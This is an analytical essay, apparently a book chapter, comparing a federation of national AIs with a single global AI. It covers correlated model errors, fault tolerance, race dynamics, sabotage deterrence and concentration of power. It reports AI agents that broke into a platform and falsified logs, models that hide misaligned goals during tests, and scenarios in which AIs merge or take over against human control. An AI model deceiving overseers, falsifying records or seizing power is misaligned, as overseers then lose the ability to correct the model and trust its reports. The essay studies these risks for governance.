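A country with enough spare capacity to leave a joint system is also better prepared if that system breaks down. On November 18, 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to about a fifth of all websites, disrupted the social network X and the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025). Competing companies run the two chatbots, but both depended on Cloudflare. Engineers call such a supplier a single point of failure, because its breakdown stops everything that relies on it.

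The operators of a single global AI could keep spare copies on several continents. This would protect it against a fire or a cut cable, but not against a faulty instruction that reached every copy.

A federation is more likely to fail at the connections between its members. One country's AI might report confirmed cases while its neighbor's reports suspected ones, and the coordinator might add the two counts. Or two members might each leave the screening of passengers on the ferry between them to the other. The joint plan would then be wrong even though every national system was working as its owner intended.

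Suppose a single global AI works 99 percent of the time, and so does each of thirty national AIs. The global AI would leave the whole world without help for about 3.7 days a year. If the national AIs fail independently, at least one is down about 26 percent of the time, but four or more are down together for only about two hours a year. The federation therefore suits a task that can go on without a member or two, but not a weakest-link task, which needs all of them.

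Systems with separate owners can still fail together. In October 2026, programmers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that helps run about 70 percent of the world's websites. The flaws let attackers into a server without a password. Government agencies in countries from Australia to Finland took sites offline, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). Those agencies answered to different governments, but their sites relied on the same language. Many large platforms written in other languages stayed up. There was little evidence of damaging attacks in the first days, so most of the disruption came from precautions.

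The common language also made the repair easier because one fix worked for everyone who installed it, though some site owners might not install it for months. The authority behind a single global AI could repair every copy in an afternoon, but it could spread a bad update just as fast.

### When five systems vote

Independent systems can correct one another's mistakes by voting. Suppose five AIs judge whether a cluster of pneumonia cases is a new virus, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.9 percent of the time.

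Now suppose half of each system's errors are correlated failures, meaning that the systems fail together because of a shared cause, such as mislabeled lung scans that all five developers used in training. In 5 percent of cases, this shared cause makes all five systems wrong, so the majority vote is wrong too. In the remaining cases, each system errs independently about 5.3 percent of the time, which adds only about 0.13 percentage points to the majority's error rate, for a total of about 5.1 percent.

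| Share of each system's errors with one common cause | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 15 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| A tenth | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Once the systems share half their errors, adding ten more barely helps. Reducing the shared part from half to a tenth helps much more, even with only five systems.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. When half the errors have a common cause, a wrong majority of five is unanimous about 97 percent of the time, compared with only about 0.1 percent when errors are independent. A health minister who looked for dissent as a warning sign would therefore usually find none when shared errors had made the majority wrong.

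The arithmetic is the same whoever owns the systems, so national control improves a vote only if it brings in different models.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most of them with ten options, the study compared 349 models and found that two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choice.

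Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often than others. Accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. The remaining errors of a federation's AIs might therefore become more alike as those AIs improve.

Two models can choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, even if they share no flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. It scores pairs of models on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

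They also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They had 38 models respond to open-ended prompts and compressed the responses in pairs, as a computer zips files. Two texts with common patterns take up less space together than two texts without them. On ten separate benchmarks, the pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167 on the scale of shared failure, and the pairs with the least similar patterns averaged 0.086. Comparing the meaning of the responses did not help predict shared failure, as the most similar pairs averaged 0.141 and the least similar 0.139. The link between compression and failure is modest, but it suggests that choosing models with less similar patterns could remove about half of the excess agreement.

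Shared errors can defeat a majority vote whether they come from a common flaw in the models or from a misleading question. In a benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not reveal which one.

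Weak models probably lowered the vote's accuracy as well. But if 15 models were each right 70 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95 percent of the time, so weakness alone is an unlikely explanation.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size and every pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error (its average squared size, if the forecasters have no overall bias) to

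(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

of its value for one forecaster. For three models with r = 0.77, that is 0.85, so three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Three people with r = 0.2 would be worth about 2.1. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

### Would national systems be independent?

If a government trains an open-weight model further on its own laws and languages, most of the original mistakes could remain. In the data that Kim, Garg and colleagues studied, two of Meta's Llama models, one of them able to process images, chose the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. That is only one pair, and a country that added a lot of its own data might get a more distinctive model.

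Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee that national AIs will make different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between the models. A federation would do better to give its members' systems the same test questions and count the errors they share.

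National data could make national AIs more independent than these tests suggest. Every model in the tests answered the same questions, but national AIs would use different hospital records, so a faulty laboratory in one country would mislead only that country's AI. The advantage would shrink if all members relied on the same outside data, such as one company's satellite images.

Governments may also have little reason to choose different models, since each would probably want the most accurate one for its own hospitals. If all thirty chose that model, each might be right more often, but they would tend to be wrong at the same time. Variety is something like the public goods discussed earlier, because a country that accepts a slightly worse model bears the loss while the whole federation gains some protection. A common fund could pay a few members to use other models, or each country could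 keep a different model in reserve to check its most important decisions.

### Members that send conflicting messages

A vote assumes that everyone sees the same ballots, but a hacked national AI could tell one neighbor that it will close its ports and another that it will keep them open. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals who surround a city and cannot tell which of them are traitors. The three had already proved that if members cannot sign their messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, whatever those members do.

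A federation of three members cannot tolerate even one unreliable member. Suppose A proposes an action to B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. The reliable members must all do the same thing, and if A is reliable, they must do what A proposed.

- A is reliable and proposes closing the ports. C is faulty and tells B that A proposed keeping them open. B must close.
- A is reliable and proposes keeping the ports open. B is faulty and tells C that A proposed closing them. C must stay open.
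- A is faulty and proposes closing to B but staying open to C. Both report truthfully what they heard.

In the last case, B receives the same messages as in the first, so it closes, while C receives the same messages as in the second, so it stays open. The two reliable members do opposite things, and no rule can prevent this because neither can tell which case it is in.

A fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each pass on what A told them, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If A tells B and C to close but tells D to stay open, each has two votes for closing and one against, so all three close. If A is reliable and D is faulty, B and C each still have two true versions and one false one.

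By the same formula, seven members can tolerate two faulty ones, and thirty can tolerate nine. Digital signatures relax the limit because they let anyone check who wrote a message and whether someone has altered it. If B and C can show each other A's two signed proposals, they know that A is faulty and can fall back on an agreed default, so three members are enough. This version assumes that messages arrive within a known time, which a federation could not count on during a disaster.

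The theorem guarantees that the reliable members agree, but not that they are right. The guarantee also no longer holds if more than f members fail at once, which a flaw in a shared model could easily cause. Thirty national AIs could tolerate nine unrelated faults but would lose the guarantee if a single fault affected ten of them.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:32 on April 28, 2025, generators in Spain began disconnecting from the grid. About 90 seconds later, Spain and Portugal had blacked out completely, cutting off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

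The official investigation, by a panel of 49 experts with chairs from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected, found that several causes interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and disconnecting generators (ENTSO-E, 2026). A generator disconnects automatically to protect itself if the voltage gets too high. If it had been helping to hold the voltage down, its disconnection pushes the voltage higher and may cause the next generator to disconnect, and a chain of these disconnections can bring down the grid.

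The failure spread from Spain to Portugal through their grid connection but caused only brief disturbances in a small area of southwest France, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. Links with France and Morocco, along with hydroelectric plants and other generators, then helped restore the supply, as ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) reported a week after the blackout. If Spain and Portugal had cut every link in advance, they would have had to restart alone.

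The panel's list also includes differences in voltage regulation practices and uneven abilities to stabilize the grid. Using different models can protect a vote among AIs from shared errors, but differences in the procedures that keep connected systems stable can be dangerous. A federation of AIs would probably work best with different models and the same emergency rules, so that every member could predict when its neighbors would close or reopen a channel.

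AIs that react automatically to one another could set off a similar cascade. Suppose one national AI wrongly reports an outbreak, and each AI that acts on the report leads r others, on average, to do the same. If r is below 1, one false alarm in a large federation grows to about 1/(1 − r) false alarms in total. If each AI warns three partners, and each partner accepts a false warning 30 percent of the time, r is 0.9 and the total is 10. If partners check more carefully and accept only 20 percent, r is 0.6 and the total falls to 2.5. If r is 1 or more, the alarm can spread through most of the federation.

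A coordinator could do much of this checking, as the orchestrators did when they limited the spread of errors in agent teams. But if a false warning got past the coordinator, it would reach every member at once. Members could also require a person to approve any border closure. This would slow an automatic cascade, but it would also delay the response to a real outbreak.

### Misalignment as a shared fault

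A misaligned AI pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not intend. If a single global AI were misaligned, all its copies would be too. National AIs adapted from one base model might also share a misalignment. Shared misalignment is worse than an ordinary shared error because a capable system might hide its goals during tests and act on them when nobody could stop it.

Developers cannot yet rule this out with confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and tests of their alignment.

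In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

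The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though METR says the company redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. A ministry that rents a foreign model would probably know even less about it than these reviewers did. Running a pandemic response would also require a highly capable AI, which would remove the reviewers' main reason for reassurance.

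In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI might automate research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", the kind of mistake a second institution is useful for catching.

The AI safety group Redwood Research points out that passing a test is reassuring only if the test catches most misaligned models. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and aligned models always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of misaligned models, a pass lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If it catches only 30 percent, a pass lowers it to about 7 percent. If thirty governments ran the same test on the same model, they would learn little more than one government would.

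Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be hard to find. A worldwide emergency might be one of these situations, and copies of one model would all face it at about the same time.

Shared faults also weaken the checks that national AIs could run on one another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. In some cases the effect was especially large for models from the same company. An inspector from a different model family would be safer, provided its developers had not trained it on the inspected model's answers.

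Variety also has a drawback, because each separately developed AI is another chance for dangerous misalignment. Suppose each of thirty independently developed national AIs has a 2 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, while a single global AI, examined by experts from every country, has a 1 percent chance. The federation then has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one misaligned member, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing ten or more. The federation would be much safer than the global AI if its other members could cut off one bad system in time, but more dangerous if one system could do irreparable damage alone. Cutting off a system would also require governments to cooperate, and some of them might be allies of the country that owned it.

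## Rivalry, deterrence and merger among several powerful systems

A government competing to build the most capable AI has a reason not to switch off its own system, even if that system is dangerous. Competition may also make dangerous systems more likely, because a developer that stops to test its AI gives rivals time to overtake it.

### Why several systems might race

Suppose two countries each want to finish a powerful AI first. Coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Thorough testing takes so long that a country that tests will lose to one that doesn't. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing if it was tested, and a 20 percent chance if it wasn't. The table shows what one country can expect on average.

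| First country's choice | Second country tests | Second country skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 57 | 16 |
| Skips the tests | 80 | 48 |

Each country does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and expect 48 instead of the 57 they would get if both tested. The core of the argument for a single system is that a developer with no rivals would test, because testing would raise its expected result from 80 to 95.

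The outcome depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. If second place were worth 70, a country whose rival tested would expect about 81 from testing and 80 from skipping, so an agreement to test could hold. Each country would still have to check that the other was testing, because skipping would still be the better choice if its rival skipped.

The United States and China have made some agreements about AI, but none that slows the race. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. After the same summit, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the two presidents agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said this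 had nothing to do with the competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it will be hard to hold either side to it.

Competition could also favor systems that devote less to human welfare. Suppose 90 percent of the world's AI capacity belongs to systems that devote some resources to human welfare and whose capacity grows by 90 percent a year. The rest belongs to systems that devote everything to expansion and double their capacity every year. If nobody intervened, the second group would overtake the first after about 43 years, even though no system had changed its goals. A single global AI would not face this pressure. Several governments could resist it by taxing or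 limiting the fastest-growing systems, but they would need an agreement to do so, and rivals find such agreements hard to keep.

These advantages of a single system begin only once it is in charge. Until then, the prospect of one system controlling everything makes coming second worth less, so competitors race faster, and it could even start a war. Duettmann, who works at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds AI research, warns in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that nuclear powers might strike first if they believed a rival was about to take over. The case for a single system is therefore much stronger for a global AI that the main powers build together than for one that a single country builds first.

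### Why several systems might be safer

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one power-seeking AI will come to dominate or several will survive, a question they call the polarity problem. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will side with humanity. People might also join coalitions of AIs and have some influence, as small states do in alliances.

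They tentatively prefer the second outcome, though they accept that people could be killed as bystanders in a long war between AIs. With thirty independent systems, the chance that at least one shares human values is about 96 percent, but the chance that most of them do is negligible. Any of the thirty could also be dangerous, so a friendly minority would have to be able to stop one that was.

Duettmann adds that a single organization would probably put less effort into testing its AI for deception than many organizations would put into finding flaws in one another's systems. A single organization might also lock in today's values, or stagnate as large institutions often do. She claims only that researchers have neglected the possibility of several systems, not that it is clearly safer or more likely.

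Having several systems also allows more than one attempt, which matters because engineers have rarely got a complicated technology right the first time. If the first powerful AI has a serious flaw but cannot take over, its developers can learn from the flaw and build the next one differently. Nobody will be able to do this if the first AI gains permanent control.

Weaker systems could also combine against a leader. An AI with 40 units of strength could defeat any one of three rivals with 20 units each, but not all three together. The rivals would have to recognize the threat in time and trust one another enough to act. If the leader could double its strength in a week, it might surpass their combined strength before they acted.

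### How much of a lead is enough?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this question of timing into a simple model. The second AI begins its development some time after the first, and this delay is its lag. The leader needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second AI, which needs time to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 5, the second AI survives only if it lags the first by less than 15 days. A lag longer than 20 days would be fatal even if the defence took no time.

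They don't know the true values, so they show how different beliefs affect the answer. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. But if the average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, the chance is only about 0.3 percent, provided the actual values stay fairly close to those averages. The authors provisionally expect conditions to favour the attacker, so under their model the outcome they consider safer is less likely, unless people act to change the odds.

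An American lead of a year would be more than enough by this rule, but the model is about AIs that pursue power on their own, and a president's estimate of a national lead is a poor measure of the gap between two such AIs. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, so the leading AI's closest rival might also be American.

The faster AI systems improve themselves, the greater the advantage of a lead. A six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, but only twice as capable if it doubles every six months. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the rival gradually closes the gap. An AI may write better software in hours, but it would still have to wait for new chips and power stations to be built.

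Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the speed of development makes no difference, because in their model slower development delays both AIs equally. They contrast this with Bostrom's example of an AI that takes nine months to start driving its own improvement and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began driving its own improvement. Bostrom's view seems more realistic, since a far more capable attacker should find an attack easier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that their result would not hold if an attack's success depended on relative capability.

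The balance between attack and defence may change as both sides spend more. Suppose a national AI's software has 100 security flaws. If the defender fixes one at random and the attacker finds one at random, the attacker's flaw will still be open 99 percent of the time. If the defender fixes 90 and the attacker finds five, the attacker still gets in about 42 percent of the time. The system is safe only when the defender has fixed all 100. Attackers therefore tend to have the advantage when budgets are small, and defenders may gain it when they can afford to search thoroughly. AI that finds and repairs flaws automatically could help defenders gain it sooner.

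More rivals also make a takeover harder. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of defeating each of five independent rivals has a 59 percent chance of defeating them all. With 29 rivals the chance is about 5 percent. As with voting, shared software would remove much of this protection.

An AI might also decide that an attack is not worth the risk. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is the better choice only if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If retaliation reduced the value of a failed attack to zero, that threshold would rise to 60 percent. If trade then raised the value of peace to 80, the threshold would rise to 80 percent.

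In the model, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is more likely to defend itself than to attack, because its attack might fail and it might be the one under attack. Secrecy about who is leading could therefore help keep the peace. The usual advice in international relations is the opposite, that states avoid wars when they know one another's strength. According to the paper, that advice assumes the two sides can bargain, which the AIs in the model cannot do.

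Nuclear weapons complicate these calculations when the rivals are states. According to a commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies AI and law, the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AI undermines deterrence, the world becomes more dangerous whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. Leading the race could therefore bring a smaller advantage than states expect, but they may still act on that expectation.

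### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a way to restrain the leading AI power without waiting for a treaty or a world government. Under MAIM, if a state makes a bid for dominance through superintelligent AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds, and each state holds back because it knows this. The rivals might begin by corrupting a training run, move on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

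The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it can do any harm, instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack. Iran's opponents have tried to stop its nuclear programme in much the same way.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three parts, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

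- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If that happens, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39 percent and lowering each by ten would give 15, so modest disagreements change the result substantially. Delaney notes that the three are also not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

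MAIM depends on knowing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would often misjudge this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may be invisible until someone uses it. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress might also come suddenly, or in several laboratories at once. The spying itself could provoke a crisis, since an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

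Even a good intelligence agency could often raise false alarms. Suppose it examines 100 large AI projects, five of which are dangerous, and flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones. If a government sabotaged every flagged project, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless.

Accidents could also look like sabotage. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If a similar accident hit a Chinese data centre during a crisis, Beijing might mistake it for the first step of an American attack. The planned US-China incident channel could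 help by letting Washington explain quickly, but only if Beijing believed the explanation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and on a series of escalating responses, so that sabotage starts small and each step serves as a warning. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs develop their successors without human involvement. On most projections, this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves time to respond.

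A state could approach that line gradually, automating a little more of its research each month without ever giving rivals an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the threshold lies. But a cyberattack that blacks out a country is easier to see than a gradual increase in automated research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that deterrence depends on there being some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop before it is too late.

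Critics at the research organization RAND doubt that the threat would be credible or safe. A state would have to hit hundreds of targets in a nuclear-armed rival's territory. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers this impossible without nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side knowing that it could not win by striking first, whereas MAIM asks both sides to stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence, which could make an attack easy to trigger.

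If better security made AI projects very hard to sabotage through cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to oppose the strongest protection for AI laboratories, even though weak protection makes it easier for criminals and rivals to steal the models.

A federation of national AIs needs some way to stop a member from seizing control, and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would provide one without a central enforcer. But not every member could use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a sabotage standoff is stable only if each side can see what the others are doing and is able to disrupt it. The United States and China might meet that condition, but Malawi would not. Smaller members would depend on a large power for protection,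 or on inspections whose results everyone could see.

MAIM also conflicts with other preparations that make a federation safe. Spare computers and backup copies help a member's hospitals survive a breakdown, but they also make its AI harder to disable. A data centre might both train a new model and run an epidemic service, so an attack on the training would stop the service too. Members could reduce the conflict by keeping training and essential services in different places. They could protect the computers that run the services as well as possible, and leave the largest training centres open to inspection and far from anything people depend on.

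Mazarr would instead have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI and make themselves harder to hurt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side complete superiority. If progress were sudden, promises and hardened data centres might not be enough. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, presenting it as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

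Resilience could reduce the pressure to race. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI competition requires endurance as well as speed, and that countries good at withstanding accidents and misuse could overtake the country that built the best AI first. The chance to overtake would raise the value of second place in the earlier example from 20 towards the level at which both countries could agree to test. This would help only if governments accepted Jackson's argument before the race was over.

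### Would several systems stay separate?

Even if no AI could defeat the others, they might choose to merge. Suppose two AIs compete for 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 30 units, and the first AI has a 60 percent chance of winning the remaining 70. On average, fighting would give the first AI 42 units and its rival 28. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the first AI between 42 and 72 units.

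States in this position sometimes fight anyway. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that each side may exaggerate its strength, or may be unable to convince the other that it will keep the bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would apply to AIs. If the weaker AI handed over resources to avoid a war, the stronger one could still attack later, with an even greater advantage.

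*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, suggests that two AIs could remove the risk of betrayal by merging. They would combine their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, perhaps with a weight of 60 percent for the stronger AI and 40 percent for the weaker. They would then hand everything over to a single system that followed the combined rule. Neither could betray the other afterwards, because neither would still be a separate agent. For the same reason, they could not separate again when a task ended, as national AIs that only join for the task can.

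The two AIs would first have to verify that the new system followed the agreed rule. Unlike people, who cannot inspect one another's intentions, programs might be able to read one another's code. Duettmann hopes this ability would help AIs keep agreements for their human owners without a central broker. The same ability would make merging easier.

Wei Dai concludes that if AIs can merge, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. People then could not count on the protection that the economist Robin Hanson had hoped they would get from living under the same laws as powerful AIs. Dai also concludes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that refuses human control, and might lose out to systems that can merge freely.

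In a federation, a government's ability to withdraw its AI could therefore become a competitive handicap. A government that insists on keeping this ability prevents its AI from merging with others. If merged systems were better at winning contracts or wars, governments would feel pressure, one after another, to give up the ability to withdraw.

But all this assumes that AIs become extremely good at coordinating while people still have something to lose. Today's AIs cannot merge in this sense, and the coding agents described earlier struggled even to share a job. If AIs get better at coordinating gradually, power should also concentrate gradually, and people could notice the harm and respond. AIs might take over most decisions when they are only somewhat better than people at cooperating. Trade and law could still be useful to them then, because even the strong usually lose more by fighting.

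This is a good reply to the fear that national AIs will suddenly merge into one, but it is less reassuring about a gradual merger. Each step towards closer coordination might save money or lives, and a government that refused it would fall behind. Even if governments noticed the trend, several would have to act together to stop it. The reply also leaves open what would happen after people had handed over control.

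The argument for several systems holds only if they can cooperate well enough to unite against an AI that tries to dominate them, but not so well that they unite against the people they serve. Nobody knows how wide the range between those two limits is, or how long AIs would stay within it.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American AI and a Chinese AI negotiate peace between their countries and design a joint successor to enforce the treaty. The successor serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, although officials on both sides believe it will serve both nations. It eventually kills nearly everyone.

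The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that AIs would behave this way. Existing safeguards against war would not catch the failure it describes, because the merger looks like a diplomatic success from the outside. Governments that wanted an AI to enforce a treaty could have separate teams build and inspect it, without relying on the national AIs it was meant to restrain. They could also keep the national AIs running under government control, so that people could still switch off the enforcer if it turned out to be working for someone else.

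## Concentration of power and the designs meant to limit it

The treaty enforcer in *AI 2027* gets its power from two governments that misunderstand what they are approving. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe a more direct route, in which one project gets so far ahead that it becomes a world government without anyone having planned it. They wrote for Forethought, a research organization, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Their argument has four steps:

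1. If developers can make an AGI follow a chosen set of rules, somebody has to choose the rules. By default this is the project's governing board, which then controls the AGI and whatever later systems the AGI builds.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
3. Unless others act quickly, the project's lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
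4. The project then decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model, but only if it chose to.

A written constitution could limit the board, but someone must still interpret it and decide when to change it, so somebody would almost certainly have final authority over the rules. This argument assumes that alignment works, because a misaligned AGI could take power from everyone, including the board.

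The intelligence explosion and the resulting advantage are much less certain. They depend on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project that automates more than 99 percent of the economy and disarms rival militaries without bloodshed, though they call this speculative. A project that still needed chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands would have to bargain for them. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule out an explosion fast and concentrated enough to produce a world government, not that this is the most likely outcome.

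The risk also depends on who builds the AGI. A private company is the least likely to rule the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A national project has no higher authority over it, but other countries could demand access to the model by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A consortium of governments would be the hardest for outsiders to stop, because it might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside it. Most of the limits on a consortium would therefore have to come from its own members.

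MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a consortium, because its members could restrain one another. In their illustration, the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would have to conspire, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

That figure holds only if leaders turn authoritarian independently. Suppose half of each leader's 20 percent comes from a shared cause, such as a war or a political movement that crosses borders. The chance that all four conspire is then about 10 percent. One reader made a related objection to MacAskill and Hadshar: people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. Several democracies could therefore behave like one electorate and fail together.

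### What a single project removes

Hadshar and Davidson had earlier considered a smaller step toward centralization. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they asked what would change if the United States and its allies merged their competing AGI projects into one.

A merger would remove rival developers, whose employees understand the technology well enough to notice when another developer is hiding something and have a reason to expose it. If a developer secretly trained its AI to be loyal to one person, an engineer at a competing company might discover it. After a merger, many of the people with that skill would work for the project they ought to be checking.

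The rest of the world would also lose its choice of services. Companies that compete to sell AI have to offer good models widely and cheaply or lose customers. A single project could keep its best model for itself and charge a high price for an older one. If AI becomes as useful as Hadshar and Davidson expect, people without access to the best services will have much less power over their own lives.

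The project and the US government would probably also grow closer, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain access to government resources, and each would be less able to check the other. This would make it easier for a small group to seize power in the United States itself.

Rules could replace some of these checks. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and a law could ban it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. But competing companies have to sell good models to survive, whereas a monopoly would do so because of a policy that somebody could reverse. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough, and they asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

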